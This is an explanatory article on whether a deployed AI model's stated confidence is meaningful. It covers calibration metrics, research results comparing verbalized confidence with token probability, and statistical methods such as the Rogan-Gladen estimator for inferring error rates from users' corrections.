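# Using users' corrections to check whether a deployed AI model's stated confidence means anything

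## Stated confidence, calibration and user corrections

Language models can output a confidence level with an answer, and users may then correct the answer, discard it, ask again or carry on. A company that records both the confidence levels and these reactions might be able to learn whether the stated confidence means anything.

Suppose a user photographs lunch, and a meal-logging app writes "chicken fried rice" into the food diary with the note "90% sure". The user then changes the entry, say to pork fried rice, or leaves it. Apps like this exist, though the 90% note is invented. RP Strength's *RP Diet Coach App Update* describes a scanner that turns a photo into ingredients the user can adjust, swap or scale, and MacroFactor's *AI Food Logging* describes one that fills a plate with editable entries. The case would be much the same for office software that reads an invoice and fills in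 the "supplier" field of a form.

Suppose the maker stores the confidence shown for every entry and what the user did next. An auditor can then group the entries by confidence and calculate each group's correction rate, the share of entries that users changed. If users change 30% of the entries marked 50%, 15% of those marked 70% and 4% of those marked 90%, the confidence seems to mean something. If they change about 10% in every group, it seems meaningless.

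If users changed every wrong entry and no right one, the correction rate would equal the error rate, and a calibrated model's entries marked 90% would be corrected 10% of the time. But users differ in how carefully they check, and the confidence figure itself may influence this. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may overtrust a precise number. A low correction rate at 90% could therefore mean that the entries were right, or that people saw "90%" and didn't check.

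### Stated confidence and token probability

Stated confidence, which researchers usually call verbalized confidence, is a model's statement, in words or as a number, of how likely its output is to be correct. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for probabilities. In another version, they had models choose from phrases ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted these to numbers using a survey of how 123 people read such phrases. A model can state its confidence with its answer or afterwards. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model its own earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes.

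Token probability is different from stated confidence. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) score an answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. If "fried rice" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.6.

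The diary can print "90%" beside that same entry. The printed figure is generated text, so it may reflect how people write about certainty more than anything the model computed about fried rice. The token score can mislead too, because it measures how likely one particular wording is. A right answer with five equally good wordings can score low on each. The score also depends on the text before the answer, as Kim and Kang stress, so the same words can get different scores after different instructions.

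According to *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), outside developers may be able to see a hosted model's token probabilities but not its internal states. Stated confidence needs no such access, and it is the figure that users see and react to.

### Calibration and discrimination, on ten entries

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer can't show whether a stated confidence of 90% was right.

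Here are ten invented diary entries, six of them right.

| Stated confidence | Entries | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 3 points |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 17 points |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, weighted by how many answers fall in each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

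For the diary, that gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.12. All three gaps are overestimates, so the app's stated confidence is on average twelve percentage points too high.

The grouping was easy because the app used only three figures. When a model uses many, an analyst has to group neighbouring ones into bins, and *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) notes that different bins give different scores. For example, suppose the app had put 62% on five entries, all correct, and 68% on the other five, of which one was correct. A single bin from 60% to 70% would have an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%, for an ECE of 0.05. Splitting that bin at 65% would raise the ECE to 0.43.

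The Brier score doesn't require bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right entry and 0.81 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten entries add up to 2.26, which gives a Brier score of 0.226.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasters, who could improve their marks under some other systems by forecasting something they didn't believe. Squaring removes the temptation. If the true chance of being right is q and the forecaster states p, the expected cost works out to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster has no control over the first part, and the second disappears only when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this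 property a proper scoring rule. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2, double the modern one.)

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives ties half credit, so that a useless ranking scores 0.5. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs, the wrong answer does in 4, and the two tie in 7, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5) ÷ 24, or 0.69.

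Stated confidence tends to come in round numbers, so ties need some care. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only outright wins and gives 0.54 on the same ten entries.

The same ten entries could appear with only their displayed confidence changed. In one version, the app shows 99% for the six correct entries and 95% for the four wrong ones. In another, it shows 60% for all ten.

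| Confidence shown | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% and 50%, as before | 0.12 | 0.226 | 0.69 |
| 99% if right, 95% if wrong | 0.386 | 0.361 | 1.00 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The version that prints 99% on correct entries and 95% on wrong ones ranks the entries perfectly but is badly calibrated. A user who knew the pattern could check only the entries marked 95%, but one who took the figures at face value would accept four wrong entries. Printing 60% on every entry is accurate on average but doesn't help the user decide which entries to check. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. Such a constant makes good models look especially well calibrated, since an app that is right 95% of the time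 can print "95%" on every entry and get a perfect ECE.

The Brier score responds to both faults. Compared with the flat 60%, the app's original figures add about 0.018 to the score by being too high and subtract about 0.032 by being higher on the better entries, so the score falls from 0.240 to 0.226. But the score alone doesn't show which fault a model has. *CALIBER* (2026) reports all three measures together because a model can be calibrated on average and still fail to separate its successes from its failures.

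A correction rate that falls as confidence rises is, at best, evidence that the model ranks its answers well. An app that marks its correct entries "99%" and its wrong ones "95%" would pass an audit that looked only for this pattern, because attentive users would correct only the "95%" entries. To check whether the percentages are accurate too, the auditor has to treat the correction rate as a measure of the error rate, which means trusting that users correct nearly every error and change little else.

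### What users do with an output

Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guide for product designers, separates explicit feedback, such as a survey or a thumbs-down, from implicit feedback, which is behaviour the product logs in normal use. Apple's *Corrections* counts corrections as implicit feedback and divides them by how the user makes them. In a guided correction, the user picks from offered alternatives, which in the food diary would be a swap. In a freeform correction, the user makes the change unaided. A swap is more informative for an auditor than a deletion because it records what the user thought the answer should have been, though only if the right food was on the list.

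Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, classify the ways dissatisfied users respond in chat. Users may rephrase the request, point out an error with or without correcting it, or ask for missing information. These responses count as implicit feedback, even when the user complains directly, because nobody asked for a rating.

Each of these actions has an innocent reading as well as a damning one.

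| Action | With a wrong output | With a right output |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The app logged 200 grams of rice and the plate held 300 | The user prefers a different name for the dish |
| Swap | The chicken was pork | The user changed lunch after taking the photo |
| Deletion | The app listed a food that wasn't there | The user would rather not keep a record of dessert |
| Regeneration (asking for another output to the same request) | The first answer contained a mistake | The user wants a second version to choose from |
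| Rephrasing | The answer missed the question | The first request left out something the user needed |
| Complaint | The user knows the answer and spots the error | The user is mistaken, or dislikes a true answer |
| Abandonment (leaving without further action) | The user gave up | The user had what they came for, or the phone rang |
| Acceptance | The user never looked | The user checked, and it was fine |

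A correction is any action that changes or rejects the output. Accepting or abandoning an output does neither, and the two are hard to tell apart in many logs. For example, a diary entry that a satisfied user left alone looks the same as one that a distracted user forgot. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) calls the untouched output an "empty edit" and gives it a cost of zero.

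They treat larger edits as signs of a more deficient response, which is reasonable for the writing assistants they have in mind but can mislead an audit of correctness. Changing 20 grams of butter to 200 takes one keystroke and fixes a serious error, while a user who rewrites a whole email to sound warmer may not have found any mistakes. Products often record the kind of action as well as its size. *Promptile* (2026), a tool that suggests reusable pieces of prompts, logs whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each suggestion. These logs are enough to compute a correction rate, but the reason for each correction has to come from another source.

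### Why a company would want this audit

All the scores above require knowing which answers were right, but everyday questions, such as ones about lunch, have no answer key. Grading can be difficult even with a key. Tian and colleagues had reference answers for their quiz questions, but still used another language model to decide whether a differently worded answer meant the same thing.

Expert labels cost money. If each photo took a minute to check, an app that handles a million photos a day would need more than 2,000 dietitians working eight-hour shifts. An audit can use a sample instead, and about 400 random entries are enough to measure an accuracy near 90% to within three percentage points. But the company needs that many at each confidence level, and again whenever it changes the model. A larger model could do some of the checking, though *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* describes such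 verifiers as too costly to run on every answer. The company also can't keep asking its users for ratings, because frequent requests can annoy them, a concern that *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) gives as a reason to study implicit feedback.

Developers don't have to pay for users' corrections. Misra and colleagues point out that users edit because they need the result themselves, and argue that this makes the edits reasonably good. The argument is stronger for the food diary, because the user cooked the meal and knows about the pork and the two spoons of oil, while a dietitian paid to label it would have only the photo.

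The advantage shrinks when people ask a model a question because they don't know the answer. A user who asks how a foreign pension is taxed, and gets a wrong reply marked "90% sure", may not know enough to correct it.

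## Tests of stated confidence against known answers

There is no answer key for the questions users ask a deployed model, so researchers test models on questions with known answers. An auditor needs these results as a baseline, because even if users caught every error, their corrections could reveal only patterns that exist in the errors. The larger tests of 2026 mostly found that stated confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but not by much.

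### How well stated confidence ranks answers

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all set to answer without writing out their reasoning first. The models answered up to 2,000 factual questions from a four-option version of the SimpleQA benchmark and up to 500 ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. They then rated their confidence in each answer on a ten-step scale of phrases.

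Kumaran compared these ratings with the token probability of the option the model had picked. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and that of token probability from 0.62 to 0.80. Token probability had the higher AUROC for every model on both benchmarks. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a phrase made little difference overall, but in one case the ratings no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave 292 of 296 answers a confidence of 100, and about 60% of those 292 were right.

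With scores this low, an auditor would see little difference in error rates between high- and low-confidence answers. Suppose the food diary gets 80% of its entries right and marks half of them "high" and half "low". With an AUROC of 0.55, 17% of the "high" entries and 23% of the "low" ones would be wrong. With 0.65, the figures would be 10% and 30%. If the diary's model resembled the weaker ones in Kumaran's test, even a perfect record of corrections would show only a small gap between the two groups, and a small difference in how carefully users check them could hide that gap or produce a similar one.

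The advantage of token probability may not extend to models that reason at length before they answer. Kumaran also tested four of these, and could obtain token probabilities for two, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. Stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probability in four of the seven comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen's stated confidence scored 0.70 and its token probability 0.54. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it down, so the answer's token probability tends to be very high whether or not the answer is right. Kumaran tried to get around this on two of the benchmarks by reading the probabilities shortly before the reasoning ended. The reasoning models' stated confidence was not strong either, scoring 0.54 to 0.70 across the seven comparisons.

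### Confidence and the decision to answer

Kumaran mainly wanted to know what stated confidence tracks, given that it tracks correctness so loosely. After collecting the answers and ratings, Kumaran showed each model its answer again and asked it either to pass the answer on to a fictitious user or to abstain by replying "I don't know". Kumaran did not tell the model about this choice until after it had given its rating.

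An AUROC can describe how well confidence predicts this decision, just as it describes how well confidence predicts correctness. These are the results for SimpleQA:

| Model | Stated confidence, predicting correctness | Token probability, predicting correctness | Stated confidence, predicting the decision | Token probability, predicting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.623 | 0.786 | 0.765 |
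| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.663 | 0.796 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.742 | 0.707 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.734 | 0.653 | 0.673 |

Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted the truth for all four models. The difference averaged 0.16 across all the models, benchmarks and prompts Kumaran tried, including the reasoning models. Token probability showed no reliable difference of this kind overall, although it did for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

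The difference alone doesn't prove much. If a model stated its best estimate of being right and then withheld every answer below 70%, its stated confidence would predict the decision perfectly, however poor the estimate was. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence whatever token probability could predict. In the models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

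Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier used the model's internal activations just after the answer to predict, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would abstain when later given the choice. A classifier for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Kumaran could also make Gemma 4 abstain more often by adding an activation pattern associated with low stated confidence.

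It's less clear that readiness to commit differs from a bad estimate of correctness. A model that wrongly rates an answer as likely to be right would state high confidence and also submit the answer, and token probability might not reflect the mistake. Either way, "90%" on an entry in the food diary may be a better guide to whether the model would submit it than to whether the dish was chicken fried rice.

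The decision to abstain was only loosely related to correctness. In the earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 64% of 1,000 SimpleQA questions correctly when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it declined 57% of them and answered only 69% of the rest correctly.

### Correcting the numbers without changing the order

That earlier study also measured the gap between its four models' stated confidence and their accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.27, and most of it was easy to remove.

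Kumaran and colleagues used isotonic calibration, which replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level on a separate set of questions, under the condition that a higher level never gets a lower value. Suppose the maker of the food diary has checked 800 entries:

| Stated confidence | Entries | Right | Accuracy | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
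| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 400 | 300 | 75% | 75% |

The entries marked 80% were less accurate than those marked 70%, which breaks the condition that accuracy must not fall as stated confidence rises. The method therefore merges the two groups and assigns both their joint accuracy, 180 out of 300, or 60%. From then on, the app would show 75% wherever the model's stated confidence is 90%.

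Kumaran and colleagues fitted such a mapping for each model on 1,000 questions and applied it to 1,000 others.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | The same after remapping | ECE of raw token probability | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
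| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

After remapping, GPT-4o's stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated but still nearly useless for deciding which answers to check. The mapping can give the same confidence to two answers that used to differ, but it can't reverse their order, so it can't fix a poor ranking. With an AUROC of 0.546, accuracy hardly differs between confidence levels, so the remapped figures will mostly be close to the model's overall accuracy.

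An auditor should test whether the app gives right entries higher confidence than wrong ones before testing whether the percentages are accurate. If an app shows 99% on right entries and 95% on wrong ones, changing 99% to 100% and 95% to 0% would fix the problem completely. An app whose confidence doesn't separate right entries from wrong ones needs a different source of confidence. Even the simple fix requires expert labels, because the mapping has to come from entries that somebody has checked.

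The last table also helps explain a 2023 result that seems to contradict the newer ones. Tian and colleagues found that in models tuned to follow instructions, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability. The newer figures partly agree, since before any adjustment stated confidence had the lower ECE in three of the four models, and GPT-4o was almost a tie. Token probability is better at ranking answers, but it is better calibrated only after rescaling. Kumaran and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the options by a constant to make extreme probabilities more moderate. This lowered the ECE of token probability to between 0.03 and 0.11. So the 2023 finding was about whether the numbers could be taken at face value, and it doesn't show that stated confidence is better at picking out errors.

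Token probabilities needed the rescaling partly because of how developers train chat models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the ECE of token probability by 13 points. Using a chat format raised the ECE by almost three more points.

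### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied who appeared to have given the answer. They placed a candidate answer to an MMLU question either in the model's side of the conversation, as if it had just replied, or in the user's message. Then they asked the model how confident it was that "your answer" or "the answer" was correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so in most cases the model hadn't chosen the answer it was rating.

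The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs. Across the six models, the average difference was 18 points when confidence was given as a percentage and 27 when it was given in words, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The percentage rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by less than two for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model in the study, the difference was 11 points for percentages and 22 for words. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without a list of options.

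Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between about 200% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. It fell to between 135% and 243% when the options appeared as the user's answers. Those totals are still too high, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, as a simple improvement.

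This matters for an audit because products normally ask a model about its own output. The two studies led by Kumaran also told each model that it had given the answer itself, so the inflation may account for some of the poor calibration they found. Remapping could remove inflation that was the same for every answer. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw the largest effect on some of the wrong answers, so the inflation also damages the ranking of answers by confidence. Those wrong answers got almost no confidence when attributed to the user and up to 60% when attributed to the model.

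### A small test with much better results

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, from September 2026, reports far higher scores. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 99 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and gave a confidence figure in the same reply as each answer. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, and the ECE was below 0.05 for both.

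The sample was small and the models did well, so there were only nine errors for DeepSeek and eight for Sonnet. Each of DeepSeek's errors accounts for a ninth of the pairs behind its AUROC, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the score by 0.11. Still, bad luck with one or two questions wouldn't lower 0.956 to the 0.55 or 0.6 found in the larger studies.

Some of the difference probably comes from the type of question. In a multiple-choice test, a model that doesn't know the answer can guess correctly, and its confidence, if stated honestly, would be the same for lucky and unlucky guesses. A model that knew half the answers, guessed the rest from four options, and always said truthfully which it was doing would get 62.5% right, about the same as GPT-4o on SimpleQA, and its AUROC would be 0.90. So guessing explains a modest part of the gap. The models in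 the September test were also newer, and the trivia questions were easier. Nobody has yet run the same models on both kinds of question with enough errors to say which of these differences matters most.

In the September test, stated confidence also depended on how the request was worded. The researchers kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in words that meant the same thing, and the figures moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across the 80% line. When asked afterwards for the probability that its answer was true, DeepSeek was underconfident, giving an average of 78% to answers that were right 91% of the time. A company that rewrites its prompt should therefore expect to refit any remapping, and an auditor shouldn't pool logs from before and after the change.

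The answer key marked 14 of DeepSeek's first 100 answers as wrong, but on inspection four of those were right, and the researchers dropped a fifth question, on the origin of French fries, as disputed. In one of the four, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly said eight. If the model was sure of a right answer that the key marks wrong, the answer looks like an overconfident error. Users who change right entries would cause the same problem in a product's logs.

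Another check covered 100 statements that DeepSeek made in short biographies. Sonnet, acting as judge, found that Wikipedia contradicted 20 of them, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts. This is a warning about using another model in place of a human expert to check a product's outputs. DeepSeek's average confidence was 83% for the five remaining false statements and 92% for the supported ones, though five errors are too few to measure anything precisely.

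### What answer keys leave out

Good calibration on one set of questions is weak evidence of good calibration on another. In Kumaran's test, the ECE of GPT-4o's stated confidence was 0.24 on SimpleQA and 0.41 on MMLU-Pro, while Gemma 3's was 0.25 on SimpleQA and 0.09 on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o answered 64% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 32% of the MMLU-Pro ones. A remapping fitted on SimpleQA would have moved its confidence towards 64%, which would probably have been about thirty points too high on MMLU-Pro. A company runs the same risk if it calibrates a model on a public benchmark and then releases it to people who use it on photos of their meals.

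Users also ask for things that no answer key covers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues limit their conclusions to questions with objective answers, and the September analysis excludes subjective advice, creative writing and facts that change over time. Even meals don't fit the format well, although they have a true composition. If the plate held 220 grams of rice and the app logged 200, someone has to decide whether that counts as correct before calculating an ECE. The entry is an error with a tolerance of 5% and correct with 10%, so the same "90% sure" could look overconfident or well calibrated. A user who leaves the entry alone has also applied some tolerance, but the log doesn't record it.

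## What a correction rate can and cannot reveal about errors

Users leave some wrong entries alone and change some right ones. An auditor who knew how often they did each could work out the error rate from the correction rate. Usually the auditor doesn't know, and a bigger log of the same kind doesn't help.

### The correction-rate equation

Consider all the entries to which a model gave stated confidence s. The error rate e(s) is the share of them that are wrong. The detection rate d(s) is the share of the wrong entries that users correct, and the false correction rate f(s) is the share of the right entries that they change anyway. The correction rate r(s) is then

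r(s) = e(s) × d(s) + [1 − e(s)] × f(s)

For example, say 300 of 1,000 entries marked 70% are wrong. If users correct 60% of the wrong entries and 5% of the right ones, they change 180 wrong entries and 35 right ones, so the correction rate is 21.5%. Solving the equation for the error rate gives

e(s) = [r(s) − f(s)] ÷ [d(s) − f(s)]

With these numbers, that is 16.5 ÷ 55, or 30%.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that when a medical test misses some patients and gives positive results for some healthy people, the share of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common the disease is, and they gave the adjustment. A wrong entry corresponds to a patient, and a correction to a positive test. The detection rate corresponds to the test's sensitivity, and the false correction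 rate to the share of healthy people who test positive, which is one minus the test's specificity.

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the formula to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected women. The estimated prevalence is (5.3 − 3.1) ÷ (94.1 − 3.1), or 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study. An audit of rare errors has the same weakness, because right entries far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low false correction rate produces many of the corrections.

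The maker of a food diary rarely has a validation study. If users correct 10% of entries and the false correction rate is 5%, the error rate still depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 15% | 50% |

If users correct 3% of the entries, a guessed false correction rate of 5% must be too high, unless users are worse than chance at picking out errors, because it gives a negative error rate. Edwards and colleagues recommend discarding such combinations. The formula also fails if users change right and wrong entries at the same rate, because it then divides by zero. This would happen if users edited only for taste, and the correction rate would then be the same however many entries were wrong.

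A very low correction rate doesn't show that a model makes few errors, either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that screened the work of other AI systems handling transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known fault patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. No adjustment can produce a useful fault rate from zero flags, and the paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative when the judge misses so many faults.

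Collecting more corrections doesn't help either. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) points out that, for medical tests, the confidence interval for prevalence doesn't shrink to zero as the number of test results grows, because the test's sensitivity and specificity remain uncertain. A company with a billion logged entries could know its correction rate almost exactly and still not know whether 6% or 50% of the entries were wrong.

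### When detection is the same at every confidence level

An auditor who only wants to know whether low-confidence entries are wrong more often can manage with less. If the detection and false correction rates are the same at every confidence level, the equation becomes a straight line:

r(s) = f + (d − f) × e(s)

As long as users correct wrong entries more often than right ones, a group of entries with a higher error rate also has a higher correction rate, but the difference between groups is smaller. In the earlier example of a diary with an AUROC of 0.65, 10% of the high-confidence half and 30% of the low-confidence half are wrong. If users correct 60% of wrong entries and 5% of right ones, they correct 10.5% of the high-confidence half and 21.5% of the low-confidence half. The low-confidence half then has three times as many errors but only about twice as many corrections. An AUROC that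 treated every corrected entry as wrong and every other entry as right would be about 0.60.

If users also never change correct entries, the correction rates are 6% and 18%, which have the same three-to-one ratio as the error rates. But the auditor still couldn't tell how high the error rates were, or whether the confidence was calibrated, because error rates of 20% and 60% with 30% detection would give the same correction rates. Expert labels at one confidence level would be enough to work out the detection rate and the other error rate. If experts found that 30% of the low-confidence entries were wrong, the detection rate would have to be 60%, and the error rate in the other half would have to be 10%.

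Machine-learning researchers call this case learning from positive and unlabelled data. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, wanted to find proteins missing from a specialised database. The database listed proteins that belonged in it, but nobody had listed the ones that didn't, so all the others were unlabelled. A correction log has the same structure if users never change right entries, because a corrected entry was certainly wrong, while an untouched one could be right or wrong.

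Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled examples are "selected completely at random" from the positive ones. In the diary, this would mean that every wrong entry is equally likely to be corrected. They prove that, under this assumption, an example's probability of being positive equals its probability of having a label divided by a constant, the share of positive examples that have labels. For the diary, this gives e(s) = r(s) ÷ d. They note that the division is unnecessary if the goal is only to rank examples.

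They also show how to estimate the constant without examining any unlabelled examples, which would spare an auditor the cost of experts. They train a classifier to predict which examples have labels, then average its predictions over the labelled ones. On artificial data in which 20% of the positive examples had labels, the estimate was 19.3%. But the method works only if the classifier's inputs nearly determine whether an example is positive. Stated confidence doesn't determine whether an entry is wrong, because every confidence level contains both right and wrong entries.

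In the diary with correction rates of 6% and 18%, a quarter of the corrected entries come from the high-confidence half and three-quarters from the low-confidence half. Averaging the correction rate over these entries gives an estimated detection rate of 0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 18%, or 15%, but the true rate is 60%. Dividing the low-confidence half's 18% by this estimate gives an impossible error rate of 120%. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) call both of the usual assumptions, cleanly separable classes and completely random labels, very strong.

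Random labelling is unlikely in a food diary. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) observes that labelled examples may be the "more obviously positive" ones. A user is more likely to notice that the app has logged pork as chicken than that it has left out a spoonful of oil. That alone wouldn't change the order of the correction rates. If obvious errors were as common among the app's high-confidence mistakes as among its low-confidence ones, users would, on average, detect the same share of mistakes at both levels. The order can change when detection varies with stated confidence, and experiments suggest that it often does.

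### When detection varies with confidence

In the next two examples, users change 5% of right entries throughout, and only the error and detection rates differ.

| | Error rate | Detection rate | Errors corrected, as a share of all entries | Right entries changed, as a share of all entries | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless confidence, low | 30% | 60% | 18% | 3.5% | 21.5% |
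| Meaningless confidence, high | 30% | 20% | 6% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| Meaningful confidence, low | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% | 11% |
| Meaningful confidence, high | 5% | 80% | 4% | 4.75% | 8.75% |

In the diary with meaningless confidence, 30% of the entries are wrong whether the app's stated confidence is high or low. Users check low-confidence entries carefully and mostly skip checking high-confidence ones. The resulting correction rates, 21.5% and 9.5%, are almost the same as the 21.5% and 10.5% from the diary whose low-confidence entries were wrong three times as often as its high-confidence ones. An auditor couldn't tell from the two logs which app's confidence was useful.

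Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with a single detection rate would widen the misleading gap between the two groups. If the groups are the same size, users detect 40% of errors on average. An auditor who measured that average correctly and used it for both groups would estimate error rates of 47% and 13%. These estimates differ by 34 percentage points, compared with 12 for the correction rates, even though the two groups have the same true error rate.

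The same thing can happen with AI judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two small models on biology questions, using a third model to mark the answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. The judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 checked pairs of reviewers' comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists constant sensitivity and specificity as an assumption.

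In the diary with meaningful confidence, the low-confidence entries are wrong eight times as often as the others, but users correct 11% of them and 8.75% of the others. This could happen if the meals the app was unsure about were also hard for users to judge. A user who eats a stew in a restaurant may not know what is in it, while anyone can see that the app has logged an apple as a tomato. If users detected only 10% of the errors in dishes like the stew, the low-confidence correction rate would fall to 7%, and the low-confidence entries would appear more accurate than the others.

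In *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) use an equation of the same form for clicks on search results, with rates that depend on a result's position in the list. They prove that weighting clicks by the chance that users looked at a result can't by itself remove the extra clicks that irrelevant results get because users trust the ranking.

### Verification bias and selective labels

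Medical researchers have a name for what happens when a test result influences who gets checked. In a study with verification bias, patients with a positive test are more likely to have the definitive examination, so the examined patients are not typical. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

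| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Had cancer, among those with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors took biopsies from three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983 that uses the biopsy results in each group to estimate how many people in the whole group have cancer. If 50 of 75 biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans should have it. If 5 of 40 biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans should have it. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

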